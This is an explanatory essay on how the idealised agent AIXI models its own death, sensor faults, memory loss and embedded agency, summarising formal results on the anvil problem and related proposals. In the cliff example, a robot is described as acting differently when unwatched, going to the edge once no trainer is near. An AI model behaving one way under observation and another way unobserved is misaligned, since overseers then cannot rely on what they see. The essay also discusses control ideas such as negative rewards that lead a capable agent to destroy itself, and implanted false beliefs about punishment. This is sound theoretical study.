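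A patch can make the other rules fit the test. For example, "light at a place, but black while the cable is out" still predicts a view of the room after the hammer blow. If each patch takes 10 bits, ten tests of different kinds make the patched rule 100 bits longer, and therefore less probable, unless one patch covers several tests. The robot can therefore learn a good deal about a final failure from brief and partial ones, although no set of tests eliminates every rule that predicts a continued view of the room.

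### Watching a twin machine

In reply to *The Problem with AIXI*, the commenter matheist proposed that a robot with only one camera might learn from the destruction of another robot. Two identical agents could watch themselves in mirrors and then meet, and each might recognise that the other was like itself. Another commenter, cromulented, objected that agent A doesn't learn about death by seeing agent B destroyed, because A's own input continues and the sight of the wreck is an input like any other.

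In response, matheist described a variant in which several agents share a room, and each can plug a cable into the others to read what they observe. The agents are copies of AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. After some years, one of them might find that the shortest explanation of its own data and the others' data uses the same kind of computation for both. Someone then drops an anvil on one agent. The others plug into it, read garbage and conclude that they should stay away from anvils.

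The cable in this experiment shows directly whether a smashed camera of this model sends black frames, a frozen image or static. The robot also needs to know whether its own data are the signal from its camera or the light at the camera's position, and the twin's output does not settle that. A program can simulate the twin's broken camera correctly and still predict the robot's own data from the light at its camera's position.

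The cable does help with this second question in another way, even before the anvil falls, because its data are plainly a signal arriving at the computer. A single rule about arriving signals can cover both the camera and the cable in perhaps 60 bits, with 54 for the rule and 6 to add the second socket. A mixed rule needs 50 bits for light at a place and more for the cable. If the cable part takes 24 bits, because it can reuse some of the same code, the total is 74. The single rule is then 14 bits shorter, which makes a black image about 16,000 times as probable as a continued view of the room.

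In the reply, cromulented also mentions that a full model of AIXItl is too large for AIXItl's own hypothesis space, so no copy can fully model another. That matters little here, because the robot has to predict what the twin's camera sends, not what the twin calculates. The objection about death is harder to answer, because although a twin's failure can show the surviving agent what garbage looks like, that agent always has another observation afterwards.

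### Blaming the sensor too often

A predictor can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a real event to a faulty sensor. Suppose the robot's best hypothesis doesn't include magnetism, and a paperclip slides across the table by itself. Adding magnetism to the program takes 1,000 bits. Adding a fault that fills part of the image with random pixels takes perhaps 40 bits to specify its start, duration and affected area, so at first the fault is by far the more probable explanation.

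The fault hypothesis then loses weight with every frame. If the paperclip's movement affects 20 black or white pixels, random pixels match them with probability 2^(−20), so each frame adds 20 bits to the hypothesis's total loss. If magnetism predicts those pixels perfectly, its weight matches the fault hypothesis's after 48 frames, or less than a minute. If the correct theory takes a million extra bits instead of 1,000, catching up takes about 50,000 frames, or 14 hours. A more specific fault, such as one that shifts part of the image at a steady speed, would predict the pixels better and could stay ahead of the correct theory for longer.

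Brief events are more easily mistaken for faults. If the paperclip moves for only ten frames, the fault hypothesis loses 200 bits, for a total of 240, and magnetism is still 760 bits behind. A real event that happens only once may therefore look like a fault forever. If the event recurs, each episode needs another fault with its own start and its own random pixels, while the program for magnetism stays the same length, so the fifth episode puts magnetism ahead.

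Past sensor failures make it slightly easier for the predictor to mistake a real event for a fault. Once it has learned that one frame in a thousand starts a fault, specifying the start takes about 10 bits instead of 29. In the paperclip example, this 19-bit difference delays the correct explanation by only one frame. It matters more when the fault and the real event would look the same. For example, a black image may mean that the camera has broken or that the lights have gone out. If a microphone picked up people complaining about the dark, that would be evidence for a power cut.

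A thermometer that has shown 20 degrees all week may be stuck, or an excellent thermostat may be keeping the room at 20 degrees. Both hypotheses predict another 20, so choosing the wrong one makes no difference to a predictor that only has to forecast the reading, but it could do serious harm to an agent that has to keep the room warm. The agent could test the hypotheses by turning on a powerful heater to see whether the reading rises, or by comparing the thermometer with a second one. If it does neither, the odds between the two hypotheses stay the same however long the reading remains at 20.

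## Predicting one's own end, and damage to one's own memory

If an anvil smashes a robot's camera, the robot keeps receiving black images and can learn from them. It receives no more data if the anvil smashes the computer that runs its predictor, so it has to judge that danger beforehand, especially if it is holding the anvil itself.

### How AIXI chooses its actions

At each step, AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, chooses an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and give probabilities for the percepts. As in Solomonoff induction, shorter programs have more weight. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that at every later step it will again choose the best action given everything it has seen by then.

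Later rewards count for less, which keeps the total finite. In the examples below, the weights of all future rewards add up to 1, so a reward of 0.6 at every step is worth 0.6 in total.

The deficit can now differ from one action to another. If a robot stands on a ledge, its hypotheses may leave almost no probability missing after "stay" but a great deal after "jump". Martin and colleagues interpret the deficit after an action as AIXI's estimate of the probability that the action will kill it. Death here means only that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions.

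### Why death is worth exactly zero

A stream that has ended adds nothing more to the total reward, and neither does an endless series of zeros. Martin and colleagues use this to prove that AIXI gives a policy the same value whether the stream ends or the agent enters a permanent state with zero reward. For example, suppose an action has a 20% chance of ending the stream and otherwise leads to a reward of 0.9 at every step. The action is worth 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, and it would be worth the same if the 20% chance were of entering the zero-reward state instead. AIXI therefore treats death as worth zero, although its definition doesn't specify that value.

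The consequences depend on the reward scale. Suppose the robot on the ledge is certain that jumping ends the stream, and it earns 0.6 at every step if it stays. Staying is worth 0.6 and jumping is worth 0, so it stays. If we subtract 1 from every reward, staying is worth −0.4. Jumping is still worth 0, because a stream that has stopped contains no rewards to subtract from, so the robot jumps.

If streams never ended, subtracting 1 from every reward would lower the value of every option equally and change no decision. Martin and colleagues prove that, when streams can end, an agent that already knows its true environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, but chooses certain death whenever it can if rewards are always negative. AIXI doesn't know its environment, so negative rewards would draw it to actions that it only expects to be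 fatal.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use this by giving an agent negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could improve itself into something more dangerous. They concede that a suicidal agent is also a hazard, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be difficult.

### If the missing probability is ignorance

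Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the deficit tends to match a real chance of death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, they study what an agent would do if it instead treated the deficit as ignorance and assumed the worst continuation.

One of their examples shows how much the interpretation matters. An agent has two buttons. The safe button gives a reward of 1. The risky button gives a reward of 2, but each press has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives the reward. Successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always pressing the safe button gives a total of 1. If the agent always presses the risky button, it receives the first reward with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, for an expected total of 2/3.

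On the ignorance interpretation, the worst continuation after the interaction breaks off is the smallest possible reward at every later step. Here that reward is 1, so the risky button is worth 4/3. The table also shows what happens if we subtract 3 from both rewards.

| Rewards | Meaning of the deficit | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 2 | Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
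| −2 and −1 | Death | −2 | −1/3 |
| −2 and −1 | Ignorance, worst case | −2 | −5/3 |

An agent that interprets the deficit as death switches from the safe button to the risky one when the reward scale shifts. An agent that assumes the worst case keeps the same preference, because the worst reward shifts along with the others. But it prefers the button that may end its life, because its worst case is to go on living with the lowest reward. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations give the same values.

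A technical advantage of the ignorance interpretation is that a program can approximate the resulting values from below. This isn't always possible under the death interpretation when some rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and admit that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism.

### Survival as evidence of safety

If the true environment is computable and never ends the stream, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death correctly tends to zero with probability 1. Martin and colleagues find that survival also lowers this estimate when the environment is dangerous.

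They compare a risky environment with its safe twin, the environment we get by normalising its probabilities. Suppose the risky environment has a 1% chance of ending the stream at every step. It then gives each percept 0.99 times the probability that the safe twin gives it, so each percept that arrives lowers the odds of the risky environment against its twin by 1%. After 500 steps, the odds are 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, times their original value.

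If the two hypotheses were the only ones and started out equally likely, the odds are now 152 to 1 in favour of safety. AIXI puts its chance of dying at the next step at about 1 in 15,000, but the true risk is still 1 in 100. No percept can shift these odds back, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect.

The probability calculation is correct. Suppose 1,000 robots start in safe worlds and 1,000 in risky ones. After 500 steps, all the robots in safe worlds are still alive but only about seven of the others are, so a surviving robot is right to think that it is probably in a safe world. The seven or so survivors in risky worlds are badly wrong about which kind of world they are in, and they are the only robots there that still have decisions to make.

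### The limit theorem when nobody survives forever

Martin and colleagues also prove that if the true environment is computable and risky, then for any sequence of actions, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death at the next step tends to zero with probability 1. They add that this happens whatever the true risk is.

"With probability 1" here means probability under the true environment, and the estimate can have a limit only in a history that never ends. If there is a constant 1% risk of ending at each step, such histories have a total probability of zero. The theorem is then vacuously true, as would be a claim that the estimate tends to one half.

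If the chance of surviving forever is positive, the theorem is not vacuous, but AIXI's growing confidence is justified. For example, if the risks at successive steps are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving all of them is one half, and the risk shrinks to zero. In general, the true risks have a finite sum along almost every history that never ends, so they tend to zero.

For constant risk, a more useful result in the proof bounds the total squared difference between AIXI's probabilities and those of the safe twin, averaged over the histories that the safe twin would produce. Survival is certain in those histories, so the bound is no longer vacuous. In a typical one, AIXI's estimate of its risk tends to zero. An agent that happens to survive in the risky world sees the same kind of history.

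Dominance gives a bound on how long this could take. Any probability AIXI gives to death is probability it doesn't give to the percept that arrives. Averaged over the safe twin's histories, its risk estimates therefore sum to at most K ln 2, where K is the complexity of the safe twin. If K is 100 bits, the limit is 69.3, so on average AIXI can put the risk at 1% or more on at most about 6,930 steps. A robot that actually faced a 1% risk at each step would have less than one chance in 10^30 of surviving that many steps. The limit theorem therefore guarantees very little about any robot that is likely to exist. The falling odds against the safe twin matter much sooner, although they compare only two hypotheses.

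### A danger that the agent avoids

AIXI can also go on believing forever that an action might be fatal. In Martin and colleagues' example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff, which is always fatal. An agent that never jumps takes no risk, so its survival doesn't change the odds between the hypothesis that the jump is fatal and a hypothesis in which it is harmless. AIXI becomes certain that it will not die, because it expects to keep avoiding the edge, but it doesn't conclude that it could not die.

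A dogmatic prior also keeps AIXI from testing a threat, but here the threat is real. AIXI must consider death likely enough from the start to avoid the jump. If staying is worth 0.6, and AIXI thinks the jump leads either to death, worth 0, or to a reward of 1 at every step, it stays only if it gives death a probability above 40%.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia, the fictional defender of AIXI, proposes to create such a fear by punishing the robot more and more as it approaches the edge. The critic objects that a robot that rescues climbers has to work near edges, where a single wrong movement is fatal. The critic adds that small punishments would not deter a robot that suspects a large reward at the bottom, so the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward it could otherwise earn. The robot might also notice that punishments come only when a trainer's hand is near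 the button, and go to the edge when nobody is watching.

Xia suggests starting the robot in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body breaks. The critic doubts that anyone could confine this false belief to the one situation where it is useful. The robot might discover the trick by testing the belief elsewhere, or it might be too frightened to test anything, which could make it useless.

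### The anvil problem and the agent's memory

The anvil problem is the worry that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Whether it would depends on its estimates. Suppose a robot expects a reward of 0.6 if it leaves the anvil alone, and adding the condition "the stream ends when an anvil hits the computer" makes its best hypothesis 10 bits longer. It then gives its death a probability of about 1 in 1,000, so the expected loss is 0.0006. If it expects to gain more than that from the experiment, it drops the anvil. If the condition adds only one bit, the expected loss is 0.2, and few experiments would be worth the risk.

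Bensinger regards the anvil as a symptom of a wider problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional models of rational action separate the agent cleanly from its environment. AIXI's definition does this too. Its hypotheses describe everything that happens between an action and the next percept, but not the calculation that turns the percepts into the next action.

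Suppose a robot has memorised a four-digit door code. Opening the door is worth 1, and the short way there passes a magnet that wipes the robot's memory. The long way is worth only 0.8 because it takes more time. When AIXI evaluates the short way, it assumes that it will choose the best action at the door given everything it has seen, including the code. It therefore values the short way at about 1. But the robot would actually arrive without the code and have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it.

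In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia answers by proposing to give the robot an inner sense, a scanner that reports each of its transistors as a 0 or a 1. The critic replies that AIXI could learn to predict the scanner's readings but would still plan as if its memory were safe. Punishing the robot for tampering with its memory would achieve little if the tampering also erased the punishment.

Xia then points out that AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, so one of its programs must contain a simulation of someone who understands the danger. The critic replies that AIXI would rely on that program only if it had predicted the robot's percepts better than the other programs had. As with the broken camera, neither side has shown which program AIXI would rely on.

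### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger proposes replacing this fixed separation with hypotheses the agent can test. AIXI always identifies its experiences with the output of a program. A bridge hypothesis would instead link the agent's internal states to particular physical processes in the world it describes. The prior would favour simple universes combined with simple bridge rules.

A read-out rule covers only incoming data. A bridge hypothesis would also have to specify where the agent stores its data and computes its actions. The robot could then predict that it would reach the door without the code.

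Bensinger calls the proposal informal. Xia objects that he hasn't shown mathematically that it improves predictions, and the critic, who speaks for Bensinger here, concedes that the worry is reasonable. Bensinger thinks something better must exist because people don't drop anvils on their own heads. In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, one parent answers that their children would have made that kind of mistake long ago without supervision. Another commenter argues that humans understand death no better than AIXI does. Bensinger replies that people form roughly accurate expectations about how drugs, food and injuries will affect their minds, and that AIXI could never do this with any amount of data.

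That difference is real, but it is weak evidence for bridge hypotheses, because people also have pain, inherited fears and parents, none of which depend on how they assign probabilities to universes.

### A reply from an AIXI researcher

*The Problem with AIXI* also mentions comments on its draft from three AIXI researchers, whose names Bensinger withheld. One of them sees no real difference between the end of the stream and an endless black image with a fixed reward. Martin and colleagues' later equivalence result supports this view for decisions made in advance, if the fixed reward is zero.

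The same researcher points out that any learner can die of a danger it has not yet learned about, whether or not it understands its own algorithm. This is a good defence against the claim that AIXI is uniquely reckless, but it does not help an agent whose definition prevents it from representing the danger.

The researcher's main argument is about tampering with the agent's actions. Suppose that from step 718 on, the robot's left arm moves whenever AIXI chooses to move the right one. A program can describe this swap, so the result is still a computable environment. AIXI would believe it had chosen the right arm, see the left one move, and adjust.

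This reply also covers part of the magnet problem. A program can describe a world where the keypad registers random digits once the robot has passed the magnet. This explanation is false, but it correctly predicts that the robot will fail to open the door. If this program is 12 bits longer than its rival, the short way is still worth more than 0.999, so the robot takes it. The robot would choose the long way only if it gave failure a probability above 20%, which would require about 10 bits of evidence.

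Such evidence is hard to collect because after a complete wipe, the robot's records contain neither the code nor any sign that it once knew the code. The robot would need a trace outside its memory, such as a note in its own handwriting. If the magnet erased only the last hour, the robot might notice that the clock on the wall had jumped. It could learn to expect such jumps near magnets and still plan as if it would remember everything.

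One proposed remedy for tampered actions has the agent ignore its log of past actions and use its stored percepts to recalculate what it chose at each step. If it chose to move its right arm but its camera showed the left arm moving, it would have evidence of interference. After engineers had safely tested a few electrodes on its computer, it could infer that an anvil would permanently disrupt its actions. But the recalculation relies on the stored percepts, which the magnet destroys. Hutter's reply that AIXI can learn about its hardware by watching itself act has a similar gap, because according to Wyeth's summary it may not apply to the part that produces and stores the actions.

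### What researchers have proved since

No program can compute AIXI's actions, so AIXI is not among its own hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that if AIXI's environment contains another AIXI, the true environment is also outside the hypothesis class, and the usual guarantees no longer apply. As with the twin robots, this limits what AIXI can predict about a working copy of itself, but it matters less for predicting a wrecked one.

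When Wyeth and Hutter published their results on embeddedness in May 2025, Wyeth noted that he had been unable to find a solid formal proof that AIXI fails when it is part of the world it acts in. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI, which treats both its actions and its percepts as evidence, can fail even in a trivial environment where each percept copies the action before it. For some infinite sequences of actions, the joint prior gives the whole series of correct percepts a probability that tends to zero.

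Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because it takes the actions as given. If the copying rule takes 20 bits, the probability that ordinary AIXI gives to the whole series never falls below about one in a million. The joint prior, like the unnormalised M on doubled symbols, repeatedly gives a substantial probability to the stream ending. If that ending is interpreted as death, joint AIXI would keep expecting to die.

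The proof uses actions chosen to cause the failure, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions. Normalisation repairs the failure for deterministic environments, but whether it does so for random ones is an open problem.

| Informal claim | What is known |
|---|---|
| AIXI cannot give its own end any probability | False without normalisation, true with it |
| Surviving a risk makes the risky environment less credible than its safe twin | Martin and colleagues prove it |
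| AIXI is not among its own hypotheses | True, because no program can calculate its actions |
| A joint prior over actions and percepts fails in simple environments | Wyeth and Hutter prove it for some action sequences, but not for the agent's own |
| AIXI plans as if its memory were safe | True by definition, though a hypothesis can imitate some effects of memory loss |
| AIXI will drop an anvil on its head | Nobody has a general proof either way |

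Other researchers have changed the hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter favour reflective AIXI, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its hypotheses can use an oracle that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the same oracle, so the agent can appear among its own hypotheses. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would reason about improving its own hardware. A related design, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own policy as well as its environment.

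Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest, with a 2012 model in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. The environment can overwrite those bits, so the model covers corrupted memory directly. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about the agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) credits *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* with extending the theory to environments that contain other universal agents. Letting an agent represent itself is a necessary step, but whether it then avoids the anvil also depends on its prior and its data.

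### Three separate faults

An agent may fail to foresee its end because it has no hypothesis in which the end occurs. Normalised AIXI has no hypothesis in which it dies, and every version that plans from a complete record lacks one in which it forgets. More data cannot correct this, so someone has to change the agent's definition, for example by keeping the deficit or by including the agent's memory in the world that the hypotheses describe.

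The hypothesis may instead exist but have too little weight. Unnormalised AIXI may give the anvil a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the stream when the true chance is close to 1. A different universal machine could reverse those odds. Evidence can also help if the hypotheses differ in their predictions about something the agent survives, such as a brief power cut or a test with an electrode. Even then, a hypothesis in which the stream resumes after every interruption may fit the tests just as well.

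The agent may also have a suitable hypothesis with reasonable weight but no chance to learn from the event itself. Observing other machines can partly make up for this. Suppose 1,000 robots each face a 1% risk of failure at every step and can see one another's wrecks. About ten fail at the first step, so the survivors soon have a good estimate of the risk to the others. Each survivor still has to decide whether the same risk applies to itself. Suppose an exemption for one particular robot takes 15 bits to specify, and each step that robot survives adds 0.0145 bits in favour of the exemption. After about 1,035 steps, the hypothesis that it is exempt has the same weight as the hypothesis that it shares the risk. At a 1% risk per step, only about one robot in 33,000 would last that long.
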